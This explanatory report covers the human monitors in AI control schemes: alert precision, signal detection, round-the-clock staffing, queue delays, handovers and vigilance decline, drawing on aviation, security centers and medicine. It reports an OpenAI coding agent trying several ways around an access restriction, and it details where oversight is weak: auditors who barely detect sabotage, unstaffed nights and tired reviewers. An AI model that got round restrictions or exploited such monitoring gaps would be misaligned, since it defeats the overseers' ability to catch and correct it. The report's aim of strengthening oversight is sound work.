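# Staffing, fatigue and informal favors among the human monitors of AI systems

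## What the human monitor does in an AI control scheme

An AI control scheme is a set of safeguards meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if the system is trying to. Researchers design these schemes mainly for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision by running programs, editing files and using other tools. In a typical design, software checks what the agent does and passes suspicious cases to a person, called the human monitor. The monitor reviews the agent's actions or the alerts about them and can clear a case, stop it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise.

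The job is new, but it resembles several older ones. Analysts in security operations centers watch company networks for intruders, content moderators judge posts that users or software have flagged, and control room operators watch power plants. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people watch for rare events, and they know a good deal about when people miss them. Research on AI control is much younger and has concentrated on the software.

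### The path of a case

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a coding agent at OpenAI that hit an "Access is denied" error partway through a task an employee had given it. The agent tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to an approach that complied.

An automated monitor, often another AI model, then reads the session and scores how suspicious the agent's actions are. In March 2026, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model, which had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level. A case that the monitor passes to a person is called an alert.

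*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which the overseer gathers information, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes or does nothing, and then watches what follows. The paper separates monitoring from intervening because the two can fail for different reasons. To monitor well, a person must have the right information, notice the part that matters, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and willingness to act, and there has to be an action that would help. For example, a monitor may rightly suspect an agent but lack permission to halt it.

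The monitor also has options besides "clear" and "stop". After the access case, OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the behavior, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't disappear. The review took place after the session had ended, so it couldn't have prevented what the agent did. According to IT Brief UK, faster review could eventually allow checks before an action takes place.

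OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a person's decision to intervene. Before making that decision, the person has to see the alert, open it and read it, and how long this takes depends on the person.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Four terms help describe how well a monitor performs, whether it is software or a person. The hit rate is the share of real problems the monitor catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real problems, and precision is the share of alerts that identify real problems. Precision is the one human monitors notice as they work, because it determines how often opening an alert reveals a real problem.

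Signal detection theory explains how hits and false alarms are related. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. In this theory, every case produces some amount of evidence, measured on a single scale. Harmful cases produce more evidence on average, but some harmless cases look alarming and some harmful ones look dull. The observer picks a threshold on the scale and labels every case above it "suspicious". Harmful cases above the threshold are hits, and those below it are misses. Harmless cases above the threshold are false alarms, and those below it are correct rejections.

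Two separate quantities are at work here. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie, in other words how well the observer can tell them apart at all. The threshold is how much evidence the observer demands before speaking up. You can compute both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, using formulas that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work:

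sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the observer is guessing. A higher c means the observer needs stronger evidence before flagging something, and so flags less.

It is important to distinguish a monitor's sensitivity from their threshold for flagging because the hit rate depends on both. A monitor who flags every case has a hit rate of 100%. A monitor whose hit rate falls during a shift may have become worse at telling cases apart or may have started to demand more evidence, and the remedies differ. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that false alarms can distinguish the two explanations, because they increase when sensitivity drops and decrease when the threshold gets stricter. But if there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, the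 two explanations look the same in the data.

Monitors' evidence thresholds can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs for AI-assisted decision-making can produce the same overall accuracy while one of them changes how much evidence people require. This affected domain experts too. On a monitoring desk, the layout of an alert, or a suggested verdict at the top of it, could therefore change what monitors let through without changing their overall accuracy.

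### A million runs

Suppose that a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 runs, 10 of which are harmful. A good automated monitor, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, catches 9 of the harmful runs and misses one, which the human monitors never see. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. The human monitors therefore receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real, a precision of just under 1%.

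Varying the numbers one at a time gives a sense of what matters:

| Scenario | Alerts | Real problems among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 harmful runs instead of 10 | 1,899 | 900 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms greatly reduces the number of alerts a monitor has to review, while perfecting the hit rate barely changes it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that looks for intruders in computer networks, because intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity.

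How suspicious should the person be who opens one of these alerts? Signal detection theory has an answer, though it needs an input that no transcript contains. The best threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the evidence has to be if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula, which in terms of alerts reads:

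best threshold = (share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (value of a correct clearance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Among the 1,009 alerts, harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1. If the stakes on both sides are equal, the monitor should stop a run only when the evidence is at least 111 times likelier under "harmful" than under "harmless". If letting a harmful run through is a thousand times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the threshold drops to about 0.11, and the monitor should stop runs even when the evidence suggests fairly clearly that they are harmless. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary stop, or each monitor will rely on their own guess.

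### The reviewer who is always right

Control research usually gives the defender a limited number of human checks and assumes that each check is correct. Under that assumption, the people in the example open 1,009 alerts, dismiss the 1,000 false ones and stop the 9 real ones, and the only downside is the time this takes them.

*Chat, is this sus?*, a 2026 forum post, gives the plainest statement of a large assumption in AI control, that "humans will be perfect at auditing", and adds that people are in fact prone to fatigue and distraction. The post makes this serious point in a joke announcement of a fake product called Sentinel, which turns reading agent transcripts into a video game with power-ups and achievement levels to keep the reader stimulated. One commenter was sad that anybody could be unsure whether human auditors are imperfect. The reply called the assumption useful for research,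 since work goes faster without also running evaluations on people, and mentioned plans to test human auditors at some point. The commenter accepted that but answered that, according to industrial psychologists, even the most competent humans are never perfect at anything, including much simpler tasks.

It makes sense to hold the human part fixed when comparing automated monitors, but the resulting safety figure can mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast for a real workplace.

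*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) tested human reviewers directly. It gave 25 auditors full records of research projects, some honest and some deliberately corrupted by an expert. The auditors completed 104 audits and had 90 minutes of active work for each. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a corrupted project and one of an honest project, the corrupted project had drawn more suspicion about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, which falls within the uncertainty range of 37% to 77%. In corrupted projects, auditors fully identified the individual faults only 17% of the time.

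The results also show both quantities of signal detection theory in one set of people. If an audit counts as "suspicious" when the auditor put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, the hit rate is 51% and the false alarm rate is 31%. With a threshold of 30%, the hit rate rises to 82% and the false alarm rate to 73%. By the formulas above, d′ is about 0.5 at the first threshold and 0.3 at the second. (The invented automated monitor in the million-run example has a d′ of about 4.4.) Lowering the threshold produced more hits almost entirely by flagging more audits overall, because the auditors could barely tell the cases apart.

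If these rates applied to the example, people using the stricter setting would stop roughly 4 to 5 of the 9 real problems, along with about 310 of the 1,000 harmless runs. Reviewing all the alerts at 90 minutes each would take some 1,500 hours. This illustration is probably harsh, because the saboteur was a skilled researcher who already knew the honest result, and many alerts about coding agents must be easier to judge than a whole research project. Shenoy and colleagues also think that auditors with more experience in AI safety research might do significantly better. But their auditors knew that half of the projects were corrupted. They calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged and the same rates held, about 1.6% of flagged audits would involve real sabotage.

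### What OpenAI has published

The most concrete public figures on human monitoring come from OpenAI. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the company's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. No conversation from real use reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from the company's red-team exercises, in which people deliberately provoke bad behavior to test the safeguards. These alerts went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

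That is fewer than one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs, and about seven a day. At the alert rate of the million-run example, the same traffic would have produced tens of thousands. Two teams can plausibly read seven alerts a day with care. The implications for safety are less clear, because a low count may reflect either well-behaved agents or an automated monitor with a strict threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. It did find that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, but this is fairly weak evidence because employees report only what they happen to notice.

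OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes human response as coming after four automated layers, with the stated aim that responders can intervene before incidents escalate. This is more demanding than reading about a finished session, because someone has to be available and decide quickly enough to affect the outcome.

### How far the comparison with other jobs goes

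There is little direct evidence on people who monitor AI agents, so most of what we know has to come from similar jobs. In those jobs too, real problems are rare, software does the first sorting, and a person with limited time makes a judgment that can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The people doing them also need sleep and have managers and coworkers. Gaube and colleagues build on research into aviation and nuclear power because of these similarities, but warn that AI systems are more opaque, act more independently and can change over time.

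The biggest difference from monitoring a control room is that an AI may try to hide what it is doing. Control room studies can show how tiredness or boredom affects attention, but the equipment in them doesn't conceal its faults, so their detection rates are, if anything, too high to apply to AI monitoring. The work of security analysts and moderators is more similar, because intruders and abusive users adapt to the people watching them. Even so, those adversaries usually come from outside the organization. An AI agent works for the same organization as its monitor, and nearly everything it does is useful, so the monitor is a little like a guard who checks colleagues' bags.

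The work also differs in speed, since an agent can take many actions while a person reads a single alert. Moderation is a reasonable model for reviewing finished sessions, because moderators mostly judge material that already exists. Control rooms are a better model for stopping an agent mid-task, although a plant often gives its operators more warning.

Monitoring jobs also differ in how soon a mistake comes to light. A plant operator who overlooks an alarm often finds out within the shift, because the temperature keeps rising. A moderator's wrong removals bring appeals. A security analyst may learn of a missed intrusion months later, or never. The monitor of an AI agent is probably in the same position or a worse one, particularly if the harm is a subtle flaw in a piece of research. The auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues tested learned the truth after every audit, but a working monitor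 who wrongly clears a case usually hears nothing, so years on the job may teach less than one would expect. The organization also can't calculate its hit rate from its records unless it plants test cases with known answers in the queue.

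## Staffing a monitoring desk around the clock

AI agents can work at any hour, so a company that always wants a person ready to step in must staff the desk for all 8,760 hours of the year. A seat is a monitoring position that someone must fill for every hour of coverage.

### People per seat

A full-time employee on a 40-hour week has a contract for about 2,086 hours a year. Take off 20 days of vacation, 10 public holidays, 8 days of illness and 10 days of training, at 8 hours each, and about 1,700 hours remain. The number of people needed per seat is then:

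8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.2

Emergency call centers plan the same way. APCO's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)* is a worksheet on which their managers subtract vacation, illness, training and other absences from each person's contract hours. The number of people needed to fill one post around the clock varies by country. Soon, a company that sells scheduling software, puts it at 5.18 in the United Kingdom and 4.47 in the United States in *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*. The US figure is low partly because it counts only legally guaranteed vacation, and US law doesn't guarantee any.

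All these figures assume that people watch for their entire shift. Air traffic controllers don't. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, published by the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, controllers spent an average of 4 hours of each 8-hour shift directing traffic in 2025. Time away from the screen makes a large difference to the number of people a seat requires:

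| Hours at the desk per 8-hour shift | People per seat |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 |

Monitors may not need as much time away from the screen as air traffic controllers, but expecting them to watch for 8 hours without a break is unrealistic. Six or seven people per seat is probably a better planning figure than five.

Most security operations centers are too small to fill many seats at that rate. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that 79% of centers operate around the clock and that the most common size for a fully staffed center is 2 to 10 people. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives the same typical range but notes that some centers have hundreds of operators. At 5.2 people per seat,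 a team of 10 can fill just under two seats, and a team of 2 can keep one person on duty for about 39% of the hours in a year. Some of the team will also be engineers or managers who don't review alerts. Many centers described as running 24/7 must therefore have one person on duty at night, use an outside company, or rely on someone on call at home.

Turnover further raises the number of positions needed for each seat. In Crowley's 2025 survey, the most common tenure was 3 to 5 years. If people stay for an average of 4 years, a seat with 5.2 people loses one about every nine months. If hiring and training a replacement takes six months, the seat is short by about 0.65 of a person on average, and the organization needs nearly six positions to keep 5.2 filled.

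Hiring may be harder than managers think. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations, and the operational challenge they named most often was a shortage of skilled staff. Only 32% said that management pays close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 59% of the 69 security executives in a separate survey. The two groups didn't necessarily work at the same companies, but the gap suggests that a staffing plan should be based on who turned up for each shift rather than on what executives believe about their teams.

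### How long a case waits

A reviewer on duty may not open a new case promptly, because they may still be busy with earlier ones. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 minutes per case on average, and so can clear 3 an hour. If 2 cases arrive each hour, the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time, and in the simplest model of a queue the average case waits 40 minutes before anyone opens it. If arrivals rise to 2.7 an hour, the average wait is 3 hours.

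The formula, with λ for the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ for the number that the reviewer can clear per hour, is:

average wait = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)]

With 2 arrivals an hour, this gives 2 ÷ (3 × 1), or two-thirds of an hour. With 2.7, it gives 2.7 ÷ (3 × 0.3), or 3 hours. The spare capacity, μ − λ, matters most, and it shrinks from 1 case an hour to 0.3. As a result, the average number of cases ahead of a new one, including any the reviewer is working on, rises from two to nine, and each takes 20 minutes.

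The model has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival, always works at the same average speed and never takes a break. Cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. Review times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The model describes the queue after it has settled, so a desk that starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits for a while.

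The average also hides long waits. At 2 arrivals an hour, about 9% of cases wait more than two hours, which is a long time if an agent is still running.

Waits grow longer when alerts come in bursts, and alerts about AI agents probably do, because many agents may run the same software or share the same instructions. If an update caused 12 sessions to trigger alerts at the same moment, a reviewer with nothing else to do would still take 3 hours and 40 minutes to get to the last one, though the day's average wait might look harmless. Reviewers can take the most severe alerts first, which shortens the wait for those, but only if the automated monitor has rated their severity correctly.

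A second reviewer helps far more than one might expect. The table uses the same model, extended to several reviewers who share one queue:

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 2.7 | 1 | 90% | 3 hours |
| 2.7 | 2 | 45% | 5 minutes |
| 5.4 | 2 | 90% | 85 minutes |
| 6 | 3 | 67% | 9 minutes |

When two reviewers share a queue of 5.4 cases an hour, cases wait less than half as long as when each handles a separate queue of 2.7 an hour, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

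The last row of the table fits the million-run example, in which the automated monitor produced 1,009 alerts. If the company's agents complete a million runs a week, about 6 alerts arrive each hour. Two reviewers could clear 6 an hour at best, so the queue would keep growing. Three could keep up, and alerts would wait 9 minutes on average. Filling three seats takes 15 or 16 people, or around 20 with realistic breaks. These figures assume that a reviewer can judge an alert in 20 minutes, but Shenoy and colleagues' auditors struggled even with 90 minutes per project.

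Short waits therefore require reviewers to be idle for much of their shift. With two reviewers and 2.7 cases an hour, each is idle 55% of the time. A manager who sees this on a quiet evening will be tempted to send one reviewer home or give that person other work.

### Air traffic control in 2025 and 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to decide how much idle time to allow when staffing air traffic control nationwide. In 2025 it was short by about 3,000 to 3,500 fully certified controllers, according to Flying's *FAA ATC Workforce Plan Highlights Challenges in Ending Shortage*. In 2026 it lowered its target from 14,633 to 12,563, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan*. With roughly 11,000 certified controllers at work in April 2026, the shortfall was about 3,600 by the old target and 1,600 by the new one.

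Most of the change came from one number in the staffing model. The FAA multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by an "availability factor" to allow for leave, training and other absences, much as the calculation above converts seats into people. It cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which on its own would lower the old target to about 12,800. The lower factor reduced the calculated shortage more than a year of hiring could have. The FAA considers the new factor more accurate. The controllers' union had no part in the new plan and disputes the model behind it, Flying reported.

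Hiring fills staffing gaps slowly because new air traffic controllers need two to three years of training. In fiscal 2024 the FAA hired 1,811 people, but the number of controllers who were certified or recertifying at a new facility rose by only 108. The agency has filled gaps with overtime, and its overtime rate rose from 4.5% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2025. The FAA considers recent overtime levels far beyond reasonable and warns that chronic overtime leads to fatigue, burnout and resignations.

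The FAA also hopes to get more from its current controllers. Local managers still draw up schedules by hand, and the agency expects that modern scheduling software could raise the time each controller spends directing traffic from about 4 hours per shift to more than 5. That would be enough to meet the target, since 11,000 people at 5 hours provide as much time as 13,750 at 4. Better schedules could also move people from quiet hours to busy ones. But some of the time not spent directing traffic is a reserve that lets a tower open another position when traffic builds up, and a schedule that removes it would push the tower toward the 90% rows of the queue table.

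### Combined positions at Reagan airport

A reserve helps only if someone decides to use it. On January 29, 2025, at 8:48 p.m., an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

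The tower had a "local control" position for airplanes that were landing or taking off and a separate one for helicopters. That evening one controller was working both. Under the tower's written procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" between 10 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine the two after considering traffic, weather and staffing. A supervisor on an earlier shift had combined them at 3:40 p.m. The supervisor on duty at the time of the collision left them combined. He told investigators that this was "standard" and that he saw no need to separate them.

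Investigators couldn't establish why the earlier supervisor had combined the positions. The tower's procedures had required supervisors to log the reason until a June 2024 revision dropped the requirement.

The tower was below its target staffing level, but that didn't force the decision. Three certified controllers and one in training were on a break in the building, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor had enough people to fill both positions. Despite what press accounts of the controller shortage might suggest, the accident is a better example of rostered staff being away from their work, which a headcount of the building would not have revealed, than of understaffing.

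The workload came in bursts. The controller was handling 8 aircraft about 7 minutes before the collision and 12, including 5 helicopters, about 90 seconds before it. His radio transmissions rose from around 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident and had thought about asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left the area and the work seemed manageable again. He said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. The supervisor, however, recalled that the tower had been working with only one helicopter at a time.

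The supervisor had been supervising for more than two hours and had worked in the tower's control positions for over four. The controllers' union contract says they should not work more than two hours without a break, but it doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB judged that long hours in position and complacency had probably made him less alert. Wilson (2026), who led the group that studied the controllers' performance, told the board in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the tower's procedures also gave supervisors no tool for assessing risk as conditions changed.

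The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review it properly, and relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet was also a cause. The NTSB then listed as additional causal factors the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risk in real time, which together degraded the tower team's performance. This is a stronger finding than "contributing factor", the label it gave to the airport's excessive arrival rate, among other things. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, but it was more cautious about what a second controller would have achieved, saying that the helicopter "might have received" a better and earlier warning.

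Combining positions is sometimes reasonable. One controller at the tower told investigators that it helped him "build a bigger picture" of the traffic and meant he didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. Others preferred separate positions because they provided an extra pair of eyes and let each controller concentrate. The same is likely true of a monitoring desk, where a single reviewer may notice that two odd sessions belong together. The problem at Reagan was that an arrangement suited to light traffic continued for five hours, and separating the positions depended on a busy controller asking for help or a tired supervisor noticing that he needed it. A monitoring desk could avoid this by setting a threshold in advance, such as adding a second reviewer whenever five cases are waiting.

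The NTSB recommended that the FAA require supervisors to document why they combine any position with local control, that it limit how long supervisors work without relief, and that it give them tools for assessing risk. All three measures would be easy to apply at a monitoring desk.

### What gets lost between shifts

The supervisor at Reagan knew that the positions were combined but had no written record of why. Handovers often lose this kind of information. The outgoing monitor can easily pass on a list of open cases but may forget to mention the explanations they have ruled out or a vague suspicion about a session they cleared. The next person then repeats the work or, worse, assumes somebody has already checked.

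A seat with three 8-hour shifts a day has 1,095 handovers a year, and one with two 12-hour shifts has 730. Handovers matter more when queues are long. If cases wait 3 hours on average and shifts last 8 hours, about a third of cases arrive during one shift and stay unopened until the next. An agent's task may also run across several shifts, so nobody has watched all of it.

Asking monitors to write down their reasons helps only if the reasons are right. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts at a European security center real alarms from their own workplace and asked them whether each was a true problem and why. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study was small, with six cases at one center, but it suggests that a colleague who takes over a case may be given a wrong explanation along with a correct decision, and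 may then misjudge the next case by relying on that explanation. A handover note should therefore include the evidence, such as the relevant lines of the agent's log, and keep it separate from the monitor's interpretation.

The best-known evidence that structured handovers work comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied resident doctors at nine children's hospitals before and after they adopted a scheme called I-PASS. The doctor going off duty states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what to do if things go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals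 may explain part of the improvement. The scheme also came with training and observation, which may have mattered as much as the format. The results may not carry over fully to AI monitoring, because an AI system might try to hide a problem, while a patient isn't trying to hide an illness. Still, each part of the scheme has an obvious counterpart at a monitoring desk. Having the incoming person repeat the main points seems especially useful because it reveals misunderstandings while the outgoing person is still there.

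Shifts have to overlap for monitors to hand over properly. An extra 15 minutes at each of three daily handovers adds about 274 hours a year per seat, or 0.16 of a person, which is a small addition to the 5.2 people the seat already needs.

### Nights, weekends and other time zones

Many organizations will staff the desk only in office hours because of the cost of a seat. Forty hours is 24% of a week, so if agents work at a constant rate, about three-quarters of their alerts arrive when nobody is at the desk.

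One solution is an on-call roster, in which employees take turns being reachable by phone. This costs much less than keeping a seat filled, but it suits only rare and urgent cases. Even OpenAI's seven or so moderate alerts a day, if spread evenly around the clock, would wake the person on call about twice a night. The threshold for a call therefore has to be strict, and alerts below it wait until the desk reopens. At 2 alerts an hour, a desk that closes at 5 p.m. on Friday has 128 unread alerts by 9 a.m. on Monday, or 43 hours of work for one reviewer.

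Response time is the other weakness. Someone on call has to wake up, find a computer and log in before they can look at the case. If that takes 20 minutes, it hardly matters that a system like OpenAI's can then halt a model in seconds. A person who has just woken up is also likely to perform worse. Having software pause a suspicious agent until someone has looked at it makes the delay safer, but every false alarm then stops useful work for longer. The FAA faces a similar choice when it runs short of controllers, and says it can reduce traffic or require overtime.

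Companies can also hire contractors to cover nights. According to Crowley's 2026 survey, security centers often hand monitoring to a contractor outside office hours, or have the contractor sort alerts first and escalate some to internal staff. AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), a vendor's survey and so weaker evidence, suggests that small teams can become dependent on outside help. Among its best-rated teams, which typically had 3 to 5 people, 95% relied on an outside service or someone on call at weekends, and 71% relied on a single provider for after-hours cover. AI monitoring is harder to outsource because contractors would need access to confidential transcripts and enough knowledge of the company's ordinary work to recognize what is unusual. They would also need the authority to stop an agent, since otherwise they could only telephone someone who has it.

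A company with offices around the world can instead avoid night shifts by passing the work from one time zone to the next, an arrangement called "follow the sun". Packt's *SOC environment responsibilities* describes a version in which analysts at each office work roughly a 9-to-5 day, with a few weekend shifts. Crowley's 2026 survey found that follow the sun was the third most common setup, after a single central site and cloud-based services.

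Splitting the desk among offices in three time zones avoids night shifts but doesn't reduce the number of people needed. Each office covers 8 hours a day, seven days a week, which takes about 1.7 people per seat, so the total is still 5.2. Rounded up to whole people, each office needs at least two, or six in all. With only two, when one goes on vacation, the other has to work seven days a week or someone in another time zone has to work at night. A third person at each office would solve this but would bring the total to nine for a single seat.

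The offices also need their own managers, equipment and secure access to the transcripts, and possibly permission to send those transcripts across borders. Monitors have to hand over by video call or in writing, at the end of one person's day and the start of another's, to colleagues they may never have met and who may not share their first language. Follow-the-sun teams therefore reduce fatigue but make handovers harder. This is probably a good trade for a large company that already has suitable offices, but a company with one office and ten monitors would have to build two more teams before it saw any benefit.

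## Long watches, night shifts and lost sleep

Whether avoiding night work justifies the extra teams and money depends partly on how much a monitor's judgment suffers over a long watch or a night shift. Three processes wear monitors down on different time scales. The vigilance decrement, a fall in detection during a continuous watch, sets in within minutes. Fatigue builds up over hours and days through long shifts, lost sleep and work at the body's low point in the early morning. Burnout develops over months. A half-hour break from the screen can reverse the vigilance decrement, but it does little for someone who slept four hours.

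### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol kept missing German submarines. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. A person watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second, and had to report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. That is close to the share of real problems among the alerts in the million-run example.

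The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely. In another version, the watchers also had to listen for a telephone message. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their detection improved sharply when the message came, an hour in, and told them to try harder.

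Later experiments mostly confirmed the pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the first 75 years of research, describes a 1995 analysis in which See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. People's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The average drop ranged from 0.38 to 0.91 across the most studied kinds of task.

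### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the field's central open questions.

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than a person can restore it. The decline is often steeper when events come quickly, which supports this. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reviews experiments in which the decline was also steeper when people had to hold information in memory. However, exhausted people should slow down, and several studies of real inspection work have found that people speed up.

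The rival explanation is that boredom makes people's minds wander, so they stop responding for a while. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of a large dataset in which the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared once researchers allowed for such lapses. Mackworth's telephone call also fits this explanation, because it interrupted the monotony. But boredom should hurt performance most when little is happening, whereas airport screeners' hit rates decline most when they have many bags to inspect.

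A third possibility is that people see as well as before but demand more evidence before they report a signal. They may start out expecting too many signals and become more reluctant to report them as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account.

False alarm rates can distinguish this explanation from a loss of sensitivity. A monitor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 might catch 69% of real problems and flag 7% of harmless cases. If the hit rate then falls to 50%, the false alarm rate falls to about 2% if the threshold has become stricter, but rises to 16% if d′ has dropped to 1. Most vigilance experiments, though, produce too few false alarms for this comparison.

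Thomson and colleagues got around this problem by adding lures. Their participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the words included animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. By comparing responses to targets and lures, the researchers found that participants' thresholds had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that the study ignored much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate agree that some measured losses of sensitivity are statistical artifacts, but they think dismissing them all is unwarranted and expect several causes to operate at once. This seems right, and it means that rest alone may not be enough. A monitor whose threshold has drifted may need a reminder of what to escalate more than help staying alert.

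### Baggage screeners and mammogram readers

Airports are a good place to test the laboratory finding, because their screening software inserts images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time at the screen, after which they take a 10-minute break or switch to another task. The limit apparently comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than studies of baggage screening.

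In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. Over four months, the first group caught 85.5% of the inserted threats and the second 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate declined over time only when screeners were working unusually fast. But these screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that everyone can manage an hour. Those who answered a survey afterwards said it became difficult to continue after about 39 minutes.

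An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarize, found a clearer decline under pressure. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats they caught fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it held steady.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had far more data, with 642,035 test images and 1,482 screeners. They found that the hit rate declined slightly even within sessions of about 20 minutes. Their published estimates imply a drop of roughly half a percentage point between fairly early and fairly late in a session. Differences between people were much larger. A screener one standard deviation below average caught about 80% of the threats, while a screener one standard deviation above average caught about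 92%. If monitoring desks are similar, choosing and training the right people will improve detection more than shortening their turns at the screen.

Doctors who read mammograms have a job more like alert review. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England, about 1% of whom had cancer. They found no significant fall in cancer detection as the experts read up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which takes most of them over two hours. Meanwhile, the share of women whom the experts wanted to call back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because the experts raised fewer false alarms. They also became faster, going from 74 seconds per case to 55.

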